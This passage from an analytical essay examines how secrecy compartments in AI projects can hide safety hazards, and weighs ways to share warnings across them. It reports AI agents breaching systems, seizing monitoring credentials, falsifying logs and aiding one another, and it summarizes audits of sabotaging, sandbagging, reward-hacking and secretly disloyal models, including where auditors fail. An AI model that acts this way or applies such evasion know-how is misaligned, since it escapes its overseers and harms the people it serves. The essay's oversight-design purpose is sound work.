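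The reorganization cannot explain the missed warnings, because the Preparedness team still existed in May, June and early July. Having the team did not bring the warnings together in time. In early August, after the reported breakup, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company called a critical threshold. The company could therefore still make the kind of decision that the team's work was meant to support.

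### How AI differs from earlier secret programs

AI developers record almost everything their models do. METR and Redwood's investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. By contrast, Meselson's team had to reconstruct the Sverdlovsk outbreak from gravestones, interviews and a compensation list. The AI investigators could also run experiments on the models, whereas nobody can safely repeat a criticality accident to find out what caused it.

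Records are of little use if nobody reads them. Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly when they were used for coding inside the company, rather than during research tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is plausible, but OpenAI designed that monitoring knowing what had happened, and the June 27 alert had not prevented the break-in two weeks later.

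People cannot read this much material unaided. The outside investigators had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems also sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before human analysts see them. Analysts can therefore miss a sign because software ranked it as unimportant, even if they all have permission to read it.

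Unlike uranium, a model can also falsify records of its own activity. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read, so METR and OpenAI may be describing different records. Axios reported that in July the agents also obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. There is no public evidence that they used these credentials to hide anything, but staff could no longer assume that the tool was out of the agents' reach.

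The models also crossed boundaries meant to keep them apart. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain high-level access to an OpenAI service. In a strictly compartmentalized program, a model could do the same across compartments while each employee saw only its activity in their own compartment.

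Some of the signs may turn up outside the company. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts they had reconstructed from the edit history of a little-used German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had written to the site and that the company acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

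## Testing an AI model with restricted access

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could read the agents' messages and much of their reasoning. People who test a model before anything has gone wrong often have access to less. Testers with restricted access lack some of what the model's builders have, such as its weights, reasoning records or training data. They miss different flaws depending on what they lack.

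### Four levels of access

Evaluators with the lowest level of access, which researchers call black-box, send the model questions and read its answers. This is enough to catch flaws that appear in ordinary use, such as constant flattery.

At the second level, evaluators also see the model's reasoning records, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe models that they trained to sabotage their own company, Anthropic. In one test, a supposed employee pressed one of these models to release another AI system without authorization. The model refused and cited the rules, so its answer looked exemplary. But it had written in its reasoning that its real goal was to sabotage Anthropic, and that refusing might earn it more freedom to do so later.

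Reasoning records help less when a model does not write down its motives. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in a set of models. The auditor tended to be more successful at finding a bias by questioning a model when the model mentioned that bias more often in its reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

At the third level, evaluators have the model's weights. They can train the model further and study its internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examines models that sandbag, meaning they conceal what they can do. Some of the models imitated a weaker model so well that questioning did not expose them. Training each of these on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability.

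At the fourth level, evaluators can read the training data and records of how the developer trained the model, including which behavior the developer rewarded. This can reveal a flaw that appears only in situations the evaluators would never think to test, such as a loyalty to one politician that the model shows only to certain users.

Each level does not necessarily include the ones below it, since an evaluator could have the training data without the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it as three separate things. Someone who has the weights for two days may learn less than someone who can only ask questions but has a month.

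### The hidden-objectives audit

Marks and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the situation of insiders with unequal access. They gave a model a hidden aim and had four teams investigate it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, March 2025).

The aim involved reward models, programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models have biases, and a model can learn to exploit them. This one's hidden aim was to give whatever answers reward models would score highly, even if users did not want them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment's three stages of training on a public model, with some changes:

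1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations, needless decimal places and reminders to vote.
2. They trained it to act on most of these biases but held a few back. The public model exploited those too, which suggests that it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.
3. They trained it to resist questions about the aim. This fitted the aim itself, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws.

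*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. The teams' methods included testing the model's behavior, studying its internal activity and analyzing its training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that the successful teams relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without this data failed.

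That team had a hard task because the biases were made up. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out, outsiders cannot recognize such biases from the model's answers alone. A model that explains photosynthesis and then recommends a documentary seems to have a harmless quirk. Even someone who noticed a dozen quirks would have to guess what they had in common, and the model would not confirm the guess.

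The model's outputs contained a few clues. Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and 1.2% of the samples revealed something about the biases. When it completed a description of "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% of the samples did. In the replication, both methods almost always failed. Someone searching the training documents could find the biases described in plain language.

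This advantage comes partly from the experiment's design, because a real flaw would not usually come with documents describing it. The training history might show only what the developer had rewarded, and evaluators would have to work out the rest.

The experiment also had only four teams and one model. If one team was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, such as less skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without the data. The result is persuasive mainly because there is a clear reason the data would help.

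### When deeper access does not help

AI auditors can repeat such an investigation many times, which human teams cannot do once they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers at Anthropic gave an AI auditor the same puzzle. It could chat with the model, search its training data and study its internal activity, and the last two were both key to success. A single auditor found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it had fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many auditors raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the auditor, so it may do worse on others.

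Sheshadri and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviors. Their AI auditor could make ten guesses at each model's hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had another AI write many varied openings of texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools for studying or altering the model's internal activity did less well. They helped on the easiest models, but lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on those with the strongest training against confessing.

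One hidden behavior was skepticism toward laws that regulate AI. On one model, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, in 8 when it could also read the model's internal activity, and in 15 with the tool that wrote varied openings.

Even with access to a model's internal activity, the auditor sometimes failed because it did not understand what it saw. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. Its internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The auditor failed at the second of the five steps from a sign to a lesson.

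More access can also produce false alarms. Taylor and colleagues gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which were sandbagging. The team first had 160 person-hours to question the models and study their internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

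The researchers who built these models tried to fool the team by giving the honest ones suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives. Training on correct answers exposed the sandbagger that the team had missed, but it also improved some honest models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release can still use this method to train the model first and then measure what it can do. Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped run the experiment, notes that outside testers do not always have the access needed for this training.

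Neither the sandbagging game nor any of the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues compared gave the auditor the training data. These results therefore weaken the case for giving every evaluator the weights more than they weaken the case for letting evaluators see the training data.

### What safety staff get in practice

Most public information is about outside evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, evaluators can use existing tests to find obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot design new tests or rerun ones that failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments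 still rely on public information and products that anyone can use.

A company's own safety staff can have much better access, including to internal and less restricted models. Treutlein and colleagues trained their saboteurs on records of real work inside Anthropic, starting from a model with internal knowledge of the company. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, used a version of Claude without its usual refusals. It is less clear whether the people who judge a new model can read its full training recipe. At OpenAI, information tenting could prevent them from doing so unless the company cleared them for the project.

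Treutlein and colleagues also tested Anthropic's own audit under time pressure. The researcher who audits models before real releases had two hours to judge five models, three of which were saboteurs. An AI auditor had already produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. The researcher classified all five correctly, though the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

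The AI auditor would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs by itself. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but for the other two models, the auditor lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into an overall report. The researcher caught those two by reading some of the most suspicious transcripts himself. A manager who had access to everything but only had time to read the overall report would have missed both.

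Evaluators also need to know how the company will use the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an AI auditor the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. This raised their measure of test realism from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the models cheated, so the benefit of greater realism is still uncertain.

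Companies may test models they keep for their own use less than those they release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that companies were using such models with little scrutiny, but found no public evidence either way. They recommended testing a model for hidden aims before any internal use, and giving cleared staff and government agencies a system card, which describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. They also proposed limiting access to people who need it. A company that adopts this need-to-know rule should include its safety evaluators among those people.

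According to Wiblin (2026), METR's 2026 review let outsiders examine unreleased models in use at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. One METR reviewer worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, but none worked inside the other three companies. Participation is voluntary, and METR designed the review to be repeated every six months, even for models that the companies never release.

### A disloyal model that passes its tests

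The loyalty to a politician comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small public models to look for users whose extreme views would benefit the politician if acted on. The models encouraged these users to act, for instance through violence or sabotage, and behaved normally with everyone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations with these kinds of users.

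Suppose a secret government project has such a model. Its evaluators are cleared to see what the model produces but not how the project trained it. They hold 2,000 varied conversations with it. If one conversation in 100,000 would involve the right kind of user by chance, they have about a 1.4% chance of seeing the loyalty, so they will almost certainly report that the model passed.

An honest model would also pass, so the result is very weak evidence either way. Evaluators who initially thought there was a 1% chance of such a loyalty should lower their estimate only to 0.99%.

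More pointed questions might not help. In the experiment, auditors tried five ways of getting a model to reveal a secret loyalty. None worked when the auditors knew only that the model might have one, or even when they also knew which kind of user would trigger it. Once they knew the name of the politician it was loyal to, direct questioning detected the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models. It did so in at most 3% of attempts on models whose training data contained a smaller share of conversations teaching the loyalty.

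Suppose one evaluator may read the training data. In the experiment's most diluted version, about 3% of the conversations taught the loyalty. A random sample of 100 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of these, in which the assistant urges someone toward political violence. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 random conversations from this version by how concerning they were. It gave the highest rating to three, one of which was planted. The two false alarms would matter little, since a person could read all three conversations in a few minutes. From the planted one, the evaluators would also learn which politician to ask about.

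Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that a more careful attacker might plant the loyalty using training data that looks innocent. They also did not test methods that study a model's internal activity, which might have worked without the data. A flaw that arose by accident would leave no incriminating conversations in the data, but the training history could still explain it, as it would have in Dr. Chen's case.

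### Evaluators who are not cleared for methods

A state project might withhold its training methods from evaluators to prevent theft. If the training data were in the same compartment, fewer people could tamper with it. But only people working in the compartment could find a loyalty planted in the model, and one of them might have planted it.

Under the usual need-to-know rule, evaluators would have to explain why they needed the data. If the model had passed every test, they would have no specific suspicion to cite. The law that set up the safety board for nuclear weapons plants avoids this problem by letting the board decide what its work requires. A state AI project could give its evaluators the same right.

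The officials who decide whether to use the model might not know what the evaluators were unable to see. An evaluator can tell them without revealing any secrets by writing "passed 2,000 conversations, training data not examined" instead of "passed". The longer version makes clear that nobody has ruled out a planted loyalty.

### Access without handing over files

Every evaluator with full access is another person who could steal or leak what they see. Charnock and colleagues point out that even partial access to a model's internal numbers can let someone work out its size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. In a state project, foreign spies would have good reason to recruit evaluators who could see every compartment.

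Developers can reduce this risk by letting evaluators read secret material in a supervised, secure room and take nothing away, as other industries already do with confidential documents. Such rooms protect training data and weights well, because these are far too large to memorize, but they are much less useful for a training method that an evaluator could remember and describe later. For the most sensitive information, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. That would limit the risk to one or two people, like the small groups of reviewers proposed after the Bay of Pigs and the Iran rescue.

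Supervised queries let the whole team use the material without having a copy of it. Evaluators send a search or an experiment to the developer's servers, which log the request and return only the result. Suitable queries could have let evaluators search for the documents behind the hidden aim, train a sandbagging model on a correct answer, or draw 100 random conversations from the disloyal model's training data.

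But supervised queries could fail as Dr. Chen's requests did if a supervisor approved only those with a specific justification. Random samples avoid this problem because evaluators can request one without a specific suspicion. They should draw the sample themselves, since the training team could otherwise leave out the conversations that matter. The developer should also keep the logs away from the training team, so that anyone with something to hide cannot see what the evaluators are looking for.

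A developer reveals least by answering evaluators' questions without showing them any files. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings about a model did not contradict the company's own results. Charnock and colleagues place such yes-or-no statements at the lowest level of disclosure. These statements can give evaluators useful context, but even an honest one may be wrong if the person making it has not noticed the flaw. Evaluators also have to think of the right question. Asking whether the training data favored a particular politician might have prompted a search that exposed the loyalty, but asking only whether the data was safe might not have.

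Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarize material too sensitive to share. But in the Anthropic audit, the AI auditor's overall report left out clear evidence against two of the three saboteurs. Evaluators who receive such summaries should therefore be able to check a random sample of the original records in a secure room.

A state project would probably do best to let all evaluators run supervised queries and admit one or two of them to a secure room. The queries would be enough to find planted conversations like those in the loyalty experiment. The evaluators in the room could look for subtler problems in the training methods, such as rewarding the model for claiming that tests had passed. The project would have to trust them with the secrets that are easiest to carry out, but it already trusts everyone on the training team with those.

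## Ways to move hazard information between compartments

An evaluator who finds a planted loyalty in a model's training data still has to warn the people using the model, who may work in compartments the evaluator has never heard of. A program can pass on such warnings while keeping its compartments. The methods differ in which of the five steps from a sign to a lesson they repair, and in how much they would reveal to a spy.

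### Safety as a reason to know

Groves wanted each person to know what he needed "to do his job". The smallest reform would add the word "safely". The 2009 executive order allows this, because an agency can treat working safely as part of every authorized government function. Congress has interpreted "need to know" broadly before. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024) cites a 1998 law in which Congress declared that it had a "need to know" of alleged wrongdoing in the executive branch. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board already judges its own need to know.

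Briefing people on a danger would give those who see a sign of it the background to understand it. This worked when Feynman briefed staff at Oak Ridge. The drawback is that explaining a danger can hint at the purpose of the work, and each briefing gives that hint to more people.

The new wording alone would not have been enough at Oak Ridge. The Army believed the plant was safe, so an officer who applied the rule honestly would still have told the chemists nothing. The rule also has to admit visitors like Segrè, who understand a danger and need to check whether it exists elsewhere.

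### Hazard notices

A hazard notice tells people in other compartments what to avoid and why, but leaves out the secret design. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a suitable channel, the logged summaries that answer Dr. Chen's requests at level 3 and above. A company could also use this channel to warn compartments that have not asked. At level 4, two people must approve each transfer, and every copy carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient.

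At Dr. Chen's company, the notice might read: "Recent models may claim to have passed tests they never ran, because training rewarded the claim and nobody checked it. Rerun the tests." Someone who stole the notice would learn that the company had skipped some checks, but not how to copy the rest of its training recipe.

Notices fix the fourth and fifth steps if they give the true reason and somebody acts on them. Chernobyl's operators knew the 15-rod rule but not the reason for it, and the 1983 warning about the graphite reached every plant but changed nothing. A program could require each recipient to report what they have changed in response. It should also exempt notices from the "canary traps" used at level 4, since a safety limit altered to trace a leak could kill someone.

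The naval reactor program has circulated reports of this kind for decades, but among people who were already allowed to share a lot with each other. Someone must recognize a hazard before a notice can describe it, so notices do little for the third step.

### Compulsory reports

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, plans for a US government project to build AI that matches people at all mental tasks. Its technical teams would have to report to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team on three occasions:

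1. at regular intervals, such as every quarter
2. each time effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, grows by a set factor
3. whenever a model shows a capability on a fixed list.

In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a hundredfold increase, these would trigger six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants teams to report a capability well before it is dangerous enough to stop the project, so that leaders have time to respond.

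Compulsory reports fix the fourth step because an engineer who must report something does not have to guess whether a manager wants to hear it. A spy who read all the reports would learn how capable each model was, but little about how the teams had built it.

The fixed list is the weak point. OpenAI said its agents' behavior before the Hugging Face break-in did not fit its usual categories, so a list written in advance might have missed it too. Quarterly reports could reveal more if they had to include anything odd as well as test scores.

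Congress is considering similar duties for companies. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a bill introduced in June. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three others that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They also report that the White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. These measures would move information out of a company, but they would help people in other compartments only if the regulator or the auditors passed warnings back in.

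### CRITIC, a channel for urgent warnings

For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends copying CRITIC, the American system for rushing intelligence to the President. It was created in response to delays. According to the National Security Agency's *Did Anyone Tell the President?*, an agency alert took seven hours to leave the agency's own building when Israel attacked Egypt in October 1956.

Before CRITIC began on July 21, 1958, a critical report took an average of nine and a half hours to get from the field to an intelligence user in Washington, according to Tidwell's *Notes on the Critic System*, a declassified CIA article. Within months the average was about an hour and a half, and by the end of the first year it was an hour or less.

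Hastings-Woodhouse describes this as a drop in the time messages took to reach the White House, but Tidwell's figures measure the time to reach intelligence officers, who could still evaluate a message before passing it on. The older average also came from a study centered on a single crisis, and communications equipment improved during the year, so the new procedures cannot explain the whole drop. But the early drop is large, and Tidwell thought the system's effect was immediately apparent.

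The CIA's *Handling of Critical (CRITIC) Information* (1979) explains how the system worked two decades later. Any government official could start a message, but only the National Security Agency could distribute it. The agency sent it automatically to all recipients at once, overriding other traffic. The message was meant to arrive within ten minutes.

CRITIC's fixed list of recipients is more useful than its speed, because the sender does not have to work out who is cleared to receive the warning. Speed would have helped little in most of the cases described so far, where warnings stalled for weeks or years. The FBI employee who tried to report Mihdhar's visa in January 2000 needed other people's permission to send his draft, and it was never sent.

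Tidwell also explained why reporters in the field had to send items that looked minor. Some signs of Soviet hostile intent became critical only as part of a pattern that only officials in Washington could see. A compartment that sees one sign of an aggregate hazard likewise can't see the whole pattern. If it sends the sign to someone who receives the other signs, the channel repairs the third step as well as the fourth.

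The users did not always understand this. Some headquarters staff expected every message to contain major news. One message was 3,000 code groups long and would have taken at least half an hour to transmit. Another reporter addressed a message personally to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so nobody else could have it until someone woke him to release it.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let contractors as well as officials send such messages, and would hold regular drills. Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by going to one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer halts would need approval from more senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power.

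Short halts make it easier to act on weak evidence. In the worked example with five compartments, acting on any single sign would halt two-thirds of safe programs. That is intolerable if each halt lasts for months, but it may be acceptable if each lasts an hour while someone checks what the other four compartments have seen.

### Protected dissent

Sometimes the right people have the facts but disagree about the danger. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board in June 2026 and still advised against stopping the test. A dissent channel addresses failures at the fourth step by giving anyone who objects to such a decision a second hearing.

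Several US agencies have a channel for raising objections. Some channels only make sure that leaders hear the objection, while others try to settle it. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the second kind and recommends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process as a model. In that process, a panel of three reviews the case, and the objector can appeal. The panelists ideally have relevant expertise and come from outside the objector's chain of command. A surrogate can argue the case so that the objector stays anonymous.

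Anonymity is much harder to keep in a small compartment. If a complaint relies on facts known to twelve people, their manager has only twelve suspects. The surrogate and the panel would also have to be read in, and a sudden request to admit four outsiders would reveal that someone had objected. A program could avoid this by clearing a standing panel in advance, but that would give a spy four more people to recruit in each compartment the panel covers.

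Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often kept people from using these channels, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. The climate for speaking up in the intelligence agencies now seems poor. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that staff are learning to keep silent from firings and revoked clearances. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, says analysts hesitate to write about controversial topics, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. Himes politically opposes the administration, but such hesitation would be a natural response to the firings.

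### Whistleblower routes for cleared staff

A person whose superiors will not listen can take a warning to an inspector general or Congress. Like a dissent channel, this fixes the fourth step. It reveals secrets to a few more officials and legislators, but that risk is small compared with the risk of a leak to the press by someone who has lost faith in the official route.

Under the procedure DeVine describes for the intelligence agencies, an employee or contractor takes an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to send a credible complaint to the agency head. The head then has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions on protecting secrets.

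The 1998 law that created this route did not protect the people who used it. A presidential directive in 2012 and a law in 2014 prohibited agencies from punishing employees through their jobs or clearances, and Congress extended the protection to contractors in 2018. There are still large gaps:

- An urgent concern cannot be a difference of opinion about public policy, and a manager could describe a dispute over whether to keep training a powerful model in exactly those terms.
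- A danger to public health or safety generally has to be "substantial and specific". This is hard to show for a kind of failure that has never happened. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.
- An employee who loses a clearance in reprisal can appeal within the government but cannot sue. Under the 2012 directive, the agency head may reject the inspector general's findings.
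- The Director of National Intelligence can stop an investigation by the intelligence agencies' joint inspector general to protect vital national security interests, but must explain this to the committees within seven days.

Secrecy can block the route. For example, in May 2025 an intelligence official filed a complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence. Political Wire's *Whistleblower Complaint About Tulsi Gabbard Stalls* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the complaint's extreme classification led to months of wrangling over how to share it with Congress. The official's lawyer said he had not been allowed to see it, according to Newser's *After 8 Months, Complaint About Gabbard Still Sits in Safe*. The Daily Beast's *Tulsi Gabbard Whistleblower Hits Her With Ultimatum Over Secret Complaint* reported that Gabbard's office warned the legal team that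 it risked prosecution if it disclosed classified information to Congress.

Eight senior members of Congress finally received the complaint on February 2, 2026. Three weeks later, two of them wrote that the official still had no instructions on how to contact the committees securely (Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). Gabbard called the charge that she had hidden the complaint "a blatant lie" (Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*), and the acting inspector general had found the specific claims against her not credible. But the law made Gabbard responsible for giving those instructions even though she was the subject of the complaint. A warning about an unsafe model could be delayed just as long, and even the three weeks the law allows would be slow for a model in training.

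Inspectors general are less secure in their jobs than they used to be. President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026).

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report lawbreaking, but the risks that worry employees of private AI companies often involve no lawbreaking. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company.

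The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would protect staff who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Someone fired for such a report could get the job back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. But the bill covers only lawful disclosures and has no procedure for classified information. It would protect a warning to a supervisor or to someone with authority to act, but apparently not one to a colleague in another compartment who might recognize the problem. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

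### A small group that reads everything

A whistleblower already suspects that something is wrong, but to find an aggregate hazard that nobody suspects, someone has to look at signs from several compartments at once. The direct solution is to read the same few people into every compartment, give them no role in production, and have them report to the head of the program. This fixes the second and third steps, as long as the group has the right expertise.

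There is little direct record of such a group. Kirkpatrick and Holloway's group both proposed something close to it after their failed operations.

One disloyal member of a group that reads everything could betray the whole program. Suppose that a project has ten compartments of 50 people, and each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Spies would have access to an average of 0.49 compartments, and the chance that they have access to all ten is practically zero. Adding three people who read everything raises the average only to 0.52, but it creates a 0.3% chance that a spy has access to all ten. Foreign agencies would probably concentrate on those three people. If that made each of them ten times as likely to be a spy, the chance would rise to about 3%.

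Three people also could not read everything that a large AI project writes down. They would have to choose, and might choose badly.

### AI systems as readers

An AI system could read information from every compartment and tell people only about possible hazards. In Dr. Chen's company, it might notice that one compartment had recorded false claims about tests while another had stopped checking such claims. In principle, it could combine all five signs in the worked example without any person seeing more than one compartment.

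Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants with access to much of a company's code, might reveal compartmented information to people with no right to see it. An attacker could also tamper with a model's training data so that the model later collects and leaks secrets. Either would do the most damage in a system that reads every compartment.

The risk is greatest if people can question the system freely, and would be much smaller if the system could only fill in a form. Suppose the form names two of ten compartments and one of 20 kinds of hazard. That allows 900 possible messages, so each carries just under ten bits of information. An attacker who controlled the system and received one message a day would get about 450 characters of text in a year, which is enough to leak a very short insight but far too little to steal a model's weights. Human readers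 would also learn very little from the form, so a cleared person would still have to visit both compartments and investigate.

It is harder to know whether the system reports truthfully. A model trained the same way as the models it watches might share their flaws or cover for them. OpenAI's agents left notes to help one another and obtained credentials for a monitoring tool. The watched models also write many of the records the system would read, and could fill them with text meant to mislead it. Even an honest system can lose evidence when it summarizes its findings, as Anthropic's AI auditor did.

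Using an AI system to look for hazards across strict compartments is still mostly an idea. A project could use an older model from another developer and give it no power to act. Staff could plant signs of hazards to measure how many the model reports, and read a random sample of the records it dismisses. Planted signs are better at catching carelessness than disloyalty, because a disloyal system could report the signs it recognized as tests and hide the rest.

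### The conflict with strict separation

At RAND's level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments work in only one compartment or a closely related set. Moving to another requires a formal review and sometimes a waiting period. The rule is meant to force a foreign agency to mount a separate operation against each compartment. A safety group that reads everything would break the rule. Rotating reviewers through the compartments one at a time would break it too, because they would remember what they had read.

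| Arrangement | What security gives up | What safety gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No exceptions, with only hazard notices and compulsory reports crossing compartments | Very little | Most hazards that nobody has recognized and whose signs are in different compartments |
| A safety officer in each compartment who sends signs to a central group | One place where a spy could read all the signs | Any sign that an officer does not recognize |
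| Two or three people who read everything | The assurance that no one person can betray the whole project | Whatever they do not have time to read |
| An AI system that reads everything and fills in a form | The assurance that no one system holds all the secrets | The assurance that the reader is competent and honest |

Safety officers who pass on signs of a hazard seem to be the best starting point for most projects. In the worked example, the central group needed only a yes or no from each compartment, and no compartment had to explain its methods. The arrangement would fail in Dr. Chen's company if the training compartment's officer saw the missing check as a harmless saving.

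The central group therefore needs a way to look further. When signs from two compartments seem related, the project could read one investigator into both, for that case only. This would still break the level 5 rule, but it would expose two compartments instead of ten. The project would have to write the exception into its rules beforehand, because level 5 allows none. In return, investigators could accept the strictest personal limits that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list, including restrictions on travel and possibly living on site.
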